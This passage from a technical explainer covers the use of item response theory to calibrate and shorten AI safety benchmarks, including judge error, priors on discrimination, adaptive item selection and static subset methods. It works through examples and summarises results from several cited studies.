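Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. Models A and B both fail half the items, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But for A it flags 76% of real failures and 16% of acceptable responses, and for B it flags 90% and 30%:

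A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

B looks 14 points worse only because of the judge's errors. Equal overall accuracy on both models is therefore not enough. The judge must make each of the two kinds of error at the same rate on both models.

In practice, judges do misjudge some models more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attack methods can also make judge error unequal. Some attacks append a string of nonsense to the prompt, which may make a model ramble, and common judges tend to count some kinds of rambling as compliance. Stanford AIMS Lab groups unequal judge error with a long-known problem in human testing, where a question works differently for two equally able groups of candidates.

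If the tester knows both error rates for a given model, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for B. People have to label a sample of each model's responses to estimate the error rates.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails one item in 1,000 and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of acceptable responses, the observed failure rate is about 2.1%, and more than 95% of the flagged responses are false alarms. Missed failures weaken the evidence from a run in which the judge flags nothing. If a perfect judge finds no failures in 300 random items, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, but if the judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

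### One response or several

The same model can get different verdicts on the same item from one day to the next, even with a fixed judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses repeatedly from the same endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve their models. Verdicts on an endpoint's responses differed from earlier ones on a median of 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier judges the responses, and 25% in TruthfulQA, which applies a threshold to BLEURT-20's similarity ratings.

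That second figure is large, since two runs would disagree that often if every item had only about an 85% chance of getting its usual verdict. The judge is a plausible cause, because a small change of wording can push a similarity rating across the threshold. But the two benchmarks also contain different questions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list the provider's routing, randomness in generation and the difficulty of the items as further causes. A tester can separate the judge's variation from the model's by running the judge twice on the same stored responses and then on fresh ones, because only the second comparison includes variation in the model.

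The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model can handle randomness in a judge's verdicts because it predicts probabilities. But that randomness flattens the item response curves, so a noisy judge lowers the discrimination of every item it scores.

Asking each item several times and averaging the scores gives a more precise estimate of the model's probability of passing. Attack evaluations often use a much harsher rule, which fails the model if any response fails. Under that rule, a model with a 95% chance of passing once has only about a 60% chance of passing an item asked ten times. Item parameters estimated under one rule do not hold under another.

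### Scores between pass and fail

A pass-or-fail verdict also throws information away. On a multiple-choice item, a model that puts 95% of its probability on the right option and one that puts 55% on it both pass. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, keep the probability itself as the response. They fit the usual 2PL curve, with P as the predicted value and q as the observed one, by minimizing the sum over all responses of

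−[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary 2PL fit. The same expression also works when q is a fraction, because its derivative with respect to the exponent a(θ − b) is P − q, which averages zero at the correct parameters as long as q equals P on average, no matter how q varies around P. A single calibration can therefore use both models that return their probabilities and models that return only answers.

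In simulations that started with 100 items and 100 models with pass-or-fail responses, adding 50 models with probability responses made the item parameter estimates slightly more precise than adding 100 more pass-or-fail models did. Adding a few pass-or-fail models to 100 models with probability responses made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise responses equal weight. Takayama and Shimizu chose how noisy the simulated probabilities were, so the size of the gain may differ on real models.

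The condition that q equals P on average failed when Takayama and Shimizu used real data. They combined two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, one recording probabilities and the other recording right and wrong answers. For the 22 models on both, the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher trait estimates, largely because a model that assigns 60% probability to the right option every time has an average probability of 0.6 but answers every item correctly. When Takayama and Shimizu replaced each set of probabilities with the most probable option, the two sources agreed much better.

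For safety tests, the method suits multiple-choice benchmarks and items with several scored responses, where four refusals out of five count as four passes in five trials. It does not suit a judge's confidence rating, because that rating may not equal the model's chance of passing. Takayama and Shimizu leave judge-based scores out of their framework. Probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models, and a model that reasons before answering has no single next-word probability.

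### From responses to item parameters

Calibration starts from a response matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per item and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Spagliardi and colleagues had 82 models and 5,694 items for AIR-Bench 2024, and 29 models and 11,435 items for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark.

Items whose responses are all ones or all zeros must be removed, since any sufficiently extreme difficulty fits them. In choosing their static subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items with a variance of 0.01 or less. With 82 models, this removes only unanimous items, because an item that a single model fails has a variance of 0.012. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, also removed duplicate items and items with responses from fewer than 30 models.

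The program now has to estimate both the item parameters and the models' traits from the same table. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that the traits follow a bell curve. It starts from rough item parameters and calculates how probable each trait level is for each model, given that model's responses. It then finds the a and b for each item that best fit the responses, weighting each trait level by its probability, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The program then holds the item parameters fixed and estimates each model's θ.

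The discriminations are used both to choose items and to score responses. Takayama and Shimizu show that a 2PL trait estimate depends on a total in which each pass is weighted by its item's discrimination. Suppose two models take the same two items, one with a = 2 and one with a = 1. The first model passes only the item with a = 2, and the second passes only the other. Both score 50%, but their weighted totals are 2 and 1, so the first gets the higher θ. Errors in the discriminations can therefore put models in the wrong order.

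### Why discriminations explode

Four models have traits of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The lower two fail an item and the upper two pass it. If the item's difficulty is 0, the probability of this result is 0.21 with a discrimination of a = 1, 0.75 with a = 4, and 0.9999 with a = 20. A steeper curve always fits these responses better, so the best estimate of a is infinite.

With few models, an item that splits them perfectly may be a good one, but the split may equally be luck. If exactly five of ten models fail each of 5,000 items for reasons unrelated to the trait, about 20 of the items would still split the models perfectly, because there are 252 ways to choose the five that fail. Testing more models does not entirely solve this problem. If only one model fails an item and that model happens to have the lowest trait, the split is again perfect, and safety benchmarks contain many items that nearly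 every model passes. An adaptive test makes the problem worse because it selects steep items and so picks out the lucky ones.

Human exams may have thousands of candidates for a few dozen questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that benchmarks have far more items and far fewer test-takers. Models also tend to form clusters of similar ability instead of the bell curve that standard programs assume.

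The remedy is a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before any data come in. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for discrimination, which makes very large values improbable, and a normal prior for the item's intercept, which combines a and b. With a log-normal prior centered on 1, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of a for the same four models is about 1.0 instead of infinity. The prior has less influence as data accumulate, so with forty models in the same pattern, ten at each trait level, the estimate is about 3.9.

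Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their priors with a split-half check. They divided the models at random into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked at how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The averages over ten splits were:

| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
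| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, the items that looked best on AdvBench had estimated discriminations more than three times as high as they proved to be on other models. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so the program would have overstated these items' information roughly thirteenfold. The priors remove most of this exaggeration, but discrimination on other models is still only 68% to 76% of the estimate, so a reported standard error of 0.30 should be about 0.39 to 0.44. Estimates from the full group of models should be exaggerated somewhat less, because it is twice as large as either half.

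Only adding more models can fix the underlying shortage of test-takers. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Testing the same models again reduces noise but adds no new test-takers, and near-copies of a model don't add any either. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba, mostly from its Qwen family, so the study had fewer than 192 independent models.

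### How many parameters an item needs

The 2PL has simpler and richer relatives. The one-parameter model (1PL, or Rasch model) gives every item the same discrimination. The 3PL adds a floor c, so that even a very weak model passes with probability c:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The 4PL also adds a ceiling below 1 on the probability of passing. On exams, the floor accounts for lucky guesses and the ceiling for careless slips. In safety tests, judge error produces both. If the judge misses 10% of real failures and flags 30% of acceptable responses, a model that always responds unacceptably will be marked as passing 10% of the time, and a model that always responds acceptably will be marked as passing 70% of the time.

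More parameters always allow a closer fit, so statisticians compare models by criteria that charge for each extra one. The Akaike criterion (AIC) charges 2 points per parameter. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) charges the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 5.1 for 170 models. Lower totals are better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report the following differences from the 2PL, with negative numbers favoring the alternative:

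| Benchmark | 1PL, AIC | 1PL, BIC | 3PL, AIC | 3PL, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | +1,005 | −632 | +1,132 | +2,772 |
| HarmBench | +615 | −304 | −60 | +863 |
| SORRY-Bench | +1,088 | −280 | +450 | +1,821 |
| Do-Not-Answer | +903 | −1,560 | +1,066 | +3,532 |
| AHB | +578 | −1,539 | +603 | +2,723 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | +787 | −3,319 | +2,880 | +6,990 |
| Health-ORSC | +748 | +125 | +183 | +809 |
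| TruthfulQA | +460 | −2,089 | +1,554 | +4,106 |

The 4PL did worse than the 2PL on every benchmark by both AIC and BIC. The 3PL won only on HarmBench by AIC, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge created a floor. The two criteria disagree mainly about the 1PL, which loses on all eight benchmarks by AIC but wins on seven by BIC. On HarmBench, for example, estimating a separate discrimination for each of the 296 items improves the fit by about 1,200 points. The penalty for the added parameters is about 590 under AIC and 1,500 under BIC, so AIC favors the 2PL over the 1PL and BIC favors the 1PL.

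Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer the 2PL because the estimated discriminations vary tenfold, and because equal discriminations would remove much of the basis for choosing items. The tenfold spread is weaker evidence than it looks, since estimation error also spreads the estimates out, and the second reason is a matter of convenience. The split-half check is better evidence, because if all items discriminated equally, the top 25 in one half would not stand out in the other.

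Truong and colleagues instead kept the 1PL. In their data, which covered 22 benchmarks and 172 models, neither the 2PL nor the 3PL outperformed it, probably because there were too few models. A prior on discrimination allows a compromise between the 1PL and the 2PL. The narrower the prior, the closer all the discriminations come to a common value, and a prior of zero width turns the 2PL into the 1PL. With a few dozen models, a narrow prior is prudent.

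*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) used neural networks to fit a 4PL to 41,871 items using responses from only 12 language models. The method predicted 80% of withheld responses correctly, against about 72% for conventional fitting. But 12 pass-or-fail responses can form only 4,096 different patterns, so many items must have had identical patterns, which give no basis for assigning those items different parameters. The paper did check stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones. Because every refit used the same 12 models, this check cannot show whether 12 other models would have produced similar parameters, which a tester of new models needs to know.

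### Predicting difficulty from the text

Running every new item on a large group of models is expensive, and it saves money overall only if the bank is used often enough. Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this expense by predicting an item's difficulty from its wording. They used the language model Llama-3-8B to turn each item, together with a short description of its benchmark, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula to turn that list into a difficulty. They fitted the formula directly to the response matrix, so that the predicted difficulties matched the models' responses as closely as possible. Across the 22 benchmarks, the predicted difficulties fit the responses about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each item.

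Zhou and colleagues got a less favorable result. When they replaced each item's identity with a numerical summary of its text, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They argue that items with similar wording need not have similar measurement properties. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues worked with items that already had responses, which should be more informative than an item's resemblance to others. A sensible compromise is to center the item's prior on the predicted difficulty and update the estimate as responses arrive.

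Because the method of Truong and colleagues builds on the 1PL, it predicts how difficult new items are but not how steep they are, which also matters for adaptive testing.

They also trained a language model to write new items of a requested difficulty. The average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was about 0.15 or less, but the predictions came from their own formula, so this result shows only that the generated items satisfy the formula. A more convincing test used two sets of 1,000 generated items in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For eight models not used in the calibration, trait estimates from the generated items correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the original items, which is encouraging but based on a small sample of models.

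### When items favor particular models

Under the 2PL, a model with a higher trait has a better chance on every item. Real models have particular strengths and weaknesses, and Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, measure them with a latent space item response model. It places models and items on a shared map and subtracts the distance between them:

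P = σ(θ + β − distance)

Here β is the item's easiness. If θ + β is 1, a model at a distance of 0.5 from the item has a 62% chance of passing, and an equally able model at a distance of 3 has a 12% chance.

Luo and colleagues fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On several tasks, the items fell into groups according to their correct answer. In the Web of Lies task, for example, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both scored near 50%, and their results are consistent with giving the same answer every time. A 2PL fit would treat the two kinds of item as measures of one ability.

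They then added a term for how well each model does on items with a given correct answer. This can change rankings drastically. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but leaving the term out of their scores moved Phi-3-mini from rank 396 to 814 and DeepSeek-R1 from 344 to 97.

A ranking corrected for option-letter bias is not necessarily fairer, because the correction can also remove real differences between models. This evidently happened when Luo and colleagues tested 17 models. They scored the same multiple-choice items by option letter and by the full text of the option, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. After they removed the estimated letter effects from the letter-based scores, the correlation fell to 0.88.

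The map is therefore more useful for finding faults than for producing scores. Someone testing refusals could use it to see whether items cluster by kind of harm, language or the opening phrase of the prompt. Such clusters would mean that a single trait hides differences between models that matter to users.

### Signs of a bad calibration

A few discriminations far above the rest suggest that those items separated the models by chance, and the split-half check will show whether the high values recur with other models. The fitting program's log is also worth reading because it shows whether the fit converged. Without priors, most of the fits by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached the maximum number of iterations before converging. On several benchmarks their 4PL fitted less closely than their 3PL, which cannot happen at a true optimum because the 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case. Restarting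 the program from different initial values helps reveal such failures.

Discriminations near zero are also a warning. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of 270 items in high school mathematics had a discrimination of exactly zero. The difficulty of such an item is close to meaningless, since calculating it involves dividing by the discrimination. Some of these items may be poor, but others may be items that better models fail more often. Fitting programs usually require the discrimination to be positive, so they estimate it as close to zero for those items. The tester can find them by correlating the verdicts on each item with the models' scores on all the other items. A clearly negative correlation points to a wrong answer key, judging errors or a prompt that isn't actually harmful.

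Fitted parameters can look reasonable even when there are too few data to estimate them reliably. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes parameter recovery, a standard test for this problem. The tester treats the fitted parameters as the true values, simulates a new response matrix from them, refits the model and compares the two sets of parameters. A poor match means that there are too few responses for reliable estimates. The test can't show that the 2PL is the right model, because the new responses are simulated from the 2PL itself.

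Testers can check a calibration model by hiding a fifth of the cells in the response matrix, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden responses. Truong and colleagues report that their calibrated model scored 0.78 at telling a language model's passes from its failures, while predictions from the language model's average score got 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The average score can't do better because it gives every item the same predicted chance of a pass. Each item's pass rate among other language models is a more demanding baseline, and a calibration model that can't predict better than that provides little information about the language models.

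Factor analysis of the individual items can reveal when they measure more than one thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends it for detecting the influence of formatting, unbalanced answer labels and test items that leaked into training data. Takayama and Shimizu used a similar check on MMLU. With a single factor, the average misfit in the correlations between items was 0.07 for high school psychology and 0.19 for abstract algebra, so one trait describes the psychology items much better.

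None of these checks will reliably detect a judge whose error rates differ between models, because its errors look like real differences between the models. To detect one, people have to label a sample of responses from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the example of models A and B, the judge flagged 16% of one model's acceptable responses and 30% of the other's. The tester needs about 140 acceptable responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level.

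## Running the test item by item

Once the bank has passed these checks, the tester freezes the item parameters and can start testing new models. The program picks the most informative unused item, has the judge score the model's response, re-estimates θ from all the responses so far, and repeats. Spagliardi and colleagues start at θ = 0 and stop after a planned number of items.

### Updating the estimate

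Before the first response, the program assumes that the model's trait, θ, comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (the standard normal prior). After each response, it multiplies the curve's height at every θ by the probability of that response at that θ. The new curve is the posterior, and the estimate is the θ at which it peaks, called the posterior mode.

At the peak, the slope of the curve's logarithm is zero. That slope is

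s(θ) = −θ + Σ a(x − P)

Here x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The −θ term comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0. A safe response pushes the estimate up by a(1 − P) and an unsafe one pushes it down by aP, so surprising responses to steep items have the largest effect.

Newton's method finds the peak by dividing the slope by the curvature,

H(θ) = 1 + Σ a²P(1 − P)

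and moving the estimate by s/H. It repeats this until the slope is practically zero, which usually takes two or three steps. H is the total information from the items plus 1 from the prior, and the standard error of the estimate is 1/√H. As a safeguard, Spagliardi and colleagues limit each step to one unit. If the method still hasn't settled after 100 steps, the program searches between −8 and 8 by repeatedly halving the interval.

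The prior is essential early on. Without it, a model that passed its first item would get an infinite estimate of θ, because a higher θ always makes a pass more likely.

### Five items by hand

Suppose a bank has only five items. For each item, the table gives the chance of a safe response and the information at the three estimates used during the test. A dash marks an item the program has already used.

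| Item (a, b) | P at θ = 0 | Information | P at θ = 0.52 | Information | P at θ = 0.31 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, −1) | 0.731 | 0.20 | 0.821 | 0.15 | 0.787 | 0.17 |
| B (2, 0) | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.739 | – | 0.650 | – |
| C (1.5, 1) | 0.182 | 0.34 | 0.328 | 0.50 | 0.262 | – |
| D (0.8, 0.5) | 0.401 | 0.15 | 0.504 | 0.16 | 0.462 | 0.16 |
| E (2, 2) | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.049 | 0.19 | 0.033 | 0.13 |

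At θ = 0, item B has the most information: 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00. The model gives a safe response, and the first Newton step is

s = −0 + 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1

H = 1 + 1.00 = 2

θ = 0 + 1/2 = 0.5

At θ = 0.5, the chance of passing B is 0.731, so the second step is

s = −0.5 + 2 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.038

H = 1 + 4 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 1.79

θ = 0.5 + 0.038/1.79 = 0.52

A third step changes almost nothing. The standard error is now 1/√1.77, or 0.75.

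Item C comes next, with 1.5² × 0.328 × 0.672 = 0.50. This time the response is unsafe:

s = −0.521 + 2 × (1 − 0.739) − 1.5 × 0.328 = −0.49

H = 1 + 0.77 + 0.50 = 2.27

θ = 0.521 − 0.49/2.27 = 0.305

One more step brings the estimate to 0.31. H is now 2.35, so the standard error is 1/√2.35, or 0.65.

The program would now choose item A, narrowly ahead of D. If the model had passed C, its estimate would have risen to 0.99 and the program would have chosen E, the hardest item, with an information of 0.42.

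Five items are too few for a precise result, because the standard error would still be about 0.6 after all five. The prior also pulls extreme estimates toward its mean, so a model that passed all five items would get an estimate of only 1.82, however safe it really was.

### From θ back to a score

Most readers want a percentage, so the program has to turn θ into a prediction for the whole suite. One method, called p-IRT, counts the responses it has seen and fills in the rest with the calibrated curves:

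predicted score = (passes so far + sum of P over the unused items) / number of items in the suite

In the example, the model passed B and failed C, and the curves predict 0.787, 0.462 and 0.033 for A, D and E. The predicted score is therefore (1 + 1.282) / 5, or 46%.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this conversion in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, using an adaptive test called ATLAS on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In ATLAS's most precise setting, the predicted score differed from the real score by 2.0 to 4.8 percentage points on average. Adaptive selection was not always more accurate than random selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average error was 3.9 points with 70 adaptive items and 2.6 with 100 random items. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, 41 adaptive items did slightly better than 100 random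 ones, with an average error of 2.0 points compared with 2.4.

The formula treats the estimate of θ as exact, which is a weakness that matters for safety. Item E's predicted pass rate rises from 3% to about 6% when averaged over the values of θ that are plausible after two items. Averaging also raises small predicted failure rates on easy items, so after a short test the formula tends to underestimate rare failures.

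### Three tests of ability

Three published tests implement the loop differently. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, followed six language models through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Spagliardi and colleagues later applied their method, Fluid Benchmarking, to safety. Li and colleagues built ATLAS for finished models. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from a confidential Chinese examination for medical students.

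| | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on | 102 language models | 3,467 to 4,680 language models | More than 40,000 students |
| Curve | 2PL | 3PL | 2PL |
| First item | Always the same | Difficulty closest to 0 | Random |
| Later items | Most informative | Random choice from the five most informative | Most informative |
| Estimate | Peak of the posterior | Mean of the posterior | Mean of the posterior |
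| Stopping rule | Fixed number, from 10 to 500 | Standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with 30 to 500 items | Standard error of about 0.3 |

The choice between the peak and the mean matters mainly early in the test. After the safe response to item B, the mean is 0.61 and the peak is 0.52, and the gap shrinks with more responses.

Fisher information is also less reliable for choosing the early items, because it describes an item's value at a single trait level, and after one or two responses the estimate may be far from the truth. Zhuang and colleagues describe an alternative, Kullback–Leibler information, which measures how well an item would separate the current estimate from other trait levels. It is summed over a range that starts at three units on either side of the estimate and shrinks as responses come in. After item B, C scores highest on both measures. But E's Fisher information is less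 than 40% of C's, while its Kullback–Leibler information is about 80% of C's, because that measure allows for the model being much safer than estimated.

### When to stop

With a fixed number of items, the tester knows the cost in advance and every model gets a test of the same length. That suits a developer who tests hundreds of versions of a model during training. The drawback is that the test measures some models more precisely than others, because the item bank usually has more good items for some trait levels than for others.

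A precision target instead gives every model roughly the same standard error, but the number of items varies. Hofmann and colleagues tried it on OLMo1-7B, stopping when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a public leaderboard. The test took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. In the medical test, most middling models needed 23 to 30 items, but OpenAI's o1 needed 73. Its estimated ability was 2.25 and the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, so every question was too easy to give much information about its ability.

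The same pattern is likely in safety testing, where most items are too easy for the safest models, so these models need the longest tests and may never reach the target precision. A stopping rule based on precision therefore needs a maximum test length. It also needs a minimum, because the first few responses can be misleading. The minimum can affect test length more than the target does. With targets of 0.2 and 0.3, ATLAS averaged 30 to 37 items on all five benchmarks, close to its minimum of 30.

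A small standard error is no guarantee of a small error, either. If a standard error of 0.1 is accurate, the estimates should be off by about 0.08 on average. Li and colleagues compared their estimates at that setting with estimates from the whole bank and found these average differences:

| Benchmark | Items used | Average difference in θ |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 |
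| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 |

On three of the five benchmarks, the difference between the short test and the whole bank was nearly twice what the standard error implies. Part of the difference arose because Li and colleagues scored the two with different formulas. With the same formula for both, it fell to 0.087 on HellaSwag but stayed near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Overestimated item discriminations would produce such a gap. A tester can check for a gap by running a few models on the whole bank and comparing the results with those from the short test.

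The medical test's results, by contrast, look too good. Zheng and colleagues report that an average of 37 items ranked the 38 models in exactly the same order as all 2,815 did. But many neighboring models differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the full bank, and the short test's estimates were typically off by 0.15, so many neighbors should have swapped places. Someone should repeat the trial before others rely on that result.

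### How much the choice of items adds

Claims that an adaptive test saves 98% of the items combine the savings from asking fewer questions with the savings from asking better ones, and only the latter require an adaptive test.

In a simulation with 3,600 artificial test-takers, Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of choosing items from that of stopping early. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 items on average and random selection needed 89, which are 97.9% and 96.8% fewer than the full bank. Choosing the items shortened the test by about a third, which is worthwhile, but most of the reduction from the full bank came from stopping early. The simulated responses followed the 2PL exactly, which favors any method built on it.

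Hofmann and colleagues made a similar comparison with real models. They compared random items scored by their plain average, random items scored by a trait estimate, and the full adaptive test. They used two measures, and lower is better on both. The first was the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another benchmark of the same ability. The second was how much the results varied between successive versions of a model in training.

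| Measure | Items | Random, average score | Random, trait estimate | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The better scoring accounted for more than half of the improvement in predicted rank, and a tester can use it without adaptive item selection. Adaptive selection did more to stabilize the results, and it still helped at 500 items. For a team checking whether last week's training made a model less safe, stable results may well matter more than a shorter test.

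Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions, while Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01. Wrong answer keys tend to lower an item's discrimination, so the program rarely chooses such items. It would also skip the harmful requests in an unusual dialect, which also have low discrimination but expose real failures.

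### Quotas for harm categories

If the most informative items in a bank are all about fraud, an adaptive test may include no items about weapons. The tester can prevent this by setting a quota for each category, which is the share of the test it should get. At each step, the program picks the most informative item from the category furthest below its quota.

Quotas reduce the information a test gathers. Suppose that in the five-item example A and D are about weapons, the others are about fraud, and each category must make up half the test. After item B the program must choose a weapons item, so it takes D, which has an information value of 0.16, instead of C, which has 0.50. The loss is much smaller in a large bank, where every category is likely to have some good items at the right level.

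None of the three tests used quotas, although Li and colleagues argue that shortened benchmarks need them to stay valid. But quotas can't cover very fine categories. AIR-Bench 2024 divides its prompts into 314 kinds of risk, so a 40-item test has to leave out most of them. A few items per category also aren't enough to score each category separately. A model that passes all four of its weapons items could still have a failure rate above 50% on weapons.

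Quotas also don't turn a mixture of traits into one trait. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single trait to all six benchmarks. One model, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful during training, yet its estimated ability rose because the combined trait gave weight to the truthfulness items that followed the general trend. They went back to a separate trait for each benchmark.

A quota is too weak for the most serious harms because a good result elsewhere can outweigh a failure. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model may answer complex medical questions and still miss a basic one that a patient's safety depends on. They propose a compulsory set of basic safety questions, some of which would be hard stops. This set belongs outside the adaptive part of the test, and its results should be reported separately.

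### Keeping the same items from coming up every time

A program that always takes the most informative item gives every model the same first item and gives similar models nearly the same test. The results then depend heavily on a few items, any of which may have a flaw that went unnoticed during calibration. A developer who learned which items they were could also train a model to pass them.

ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, which loses little information when the bank is large. Li and colleagues report that two models shared between 11% and 24% of their items on average, but tests can share few items and still leave much of the bank unused. On HellaSwag, they report that the average item went to about 4.8% of the models. With 30-item tests and a bank of 5,600, the average over the whole bank would be only 0.5%. Leaving out the items that no model received would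 explain the higher figure, and in that case the tests used only about a ninth of the bank.

With this kind of random selection, a tester can't calculate a failure rate by reweighting, because only five items can be selected at each step. A tester who also needs that rate can estimate it from a separate random sample of the whole bank.

### Choosing a static subset

Spagliardi and colleagues compared five procedures for choosing a static subset, three of which use the 2PL.

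**Total Fisher information** selects the items with the highest information summed over the training models. This rule is quick, but it scores each item separately and so keeps choosing items that are informative about the same models. For example, suppose nine training models are at θ = 0 and one is at θ = 2, and the bank has many copies of items B and E. Each copy of B has a total of 9.07 and each copy of E has 1.64, so the rule selects only copies of B until they run out, which tests the model at θ = 2 poorly.

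**Marginal Fisher information** corrects this by adding one item at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors given the items already in the subset. It also starts with two copies of B. A third copy would reduce the sum to 7.37, while a copy of E would reduce it to 7.19, so E comes next. By then, the nine average models already have fairly good estimates, and the exceptional model's estimate has more room to improve.

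**Marginal Fisher information with difficulty quartiles** sorts the items into four equal groups from easiest to hardest and takes an item from each group in turn. This guarantees a range of difficulties, which gives some protection if a new model is much safer or less safe than the training models, but some of the items will be less informative about the models the tester already knows.

The other two procedures don't use item response theory. Their original versions need the probability that a model assigns to each answer, which most companies don't reveal, so Spagliardi and colleagues wrote simpler versions for pass-or-fail results.

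**Anchor Points** selects items that can stand in for others. It calculates the correlation between every pair of items across the training models, groups the items that models tend to pass or fail together, and takes the most central item of each group. Each chosen item counts in proportion to the size of its group. If one item represents a group of 70 and another represents a group of 30, a model that passes only the first scores 70%. This method can keep items that an information rule would discard. If models that fail one of the dialect requests usually fail the rest, those requests will form a group and one of them will represent it. But a single odd response then counts for the whole group. Also, the best 20 items may not include the best 10, so a tester who wants a longer test may have to start again.

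**DISCO** picks the items on which the training models disagree most. It ranks items by their entropy,

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that respond safely. The entropy is 0.69 when half the models pass and 0.33 when 90% do. DISCO is the easiest of the five to calculate, but it can't tell an item that separates safe models from unsafe ones from an item whose results are random, since both may have a pass rate of 50%.

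Any of these subsets needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose it. Li and colleagues tested ready-made subsets from an earlier project, MetaBench, and found that their accuracy varied widely. On GSM8K, estimates from a subset of 249 items differed from the whole-bank estimates by an average of 0.096, compared with 0.150 for ATLAS using 70 items. On HellaSwag, a subset of 93 items was off by 0.514, more than twice as much as 100 random items.

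### When a static subset is the better choice

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when accuracy for a given number of items matters most, and static subsets when comparability and simplicity matter more. Comparability is a strong reason to use static subsets in safety work. If two versions of a model take the same 50 items, a developer can read the responses to the items on which they differed. After two adaptive tests, the versions may have few items in common, and a regulator or journalist may reasonably ask why one model got easier questions than another.

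Speed can favor a static subset too. A tester can send all 50 prompts at once and collect the responses a minute later, but in an adaptive test the tester has to wait for each verdict before choosing the next item. Choosing the items is fast, and ATLAS took only 9 to 76 seconds per model to do it. The main obstacle is waiting for the judge, especially if the judge is a person who would rather score a batch of responses in one sitting. An adaptive test makes more sense when each response is expensive, or when the models differ so much that no single subset suits them all.

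For a single evaluation, or a benchmark with few items, calibration may not be worth the effort with either approach. In these cases, Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the whole benchmark, which also avoids any assumptions about curves and traits.

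## How many items are saved on harmful-request benchmarks

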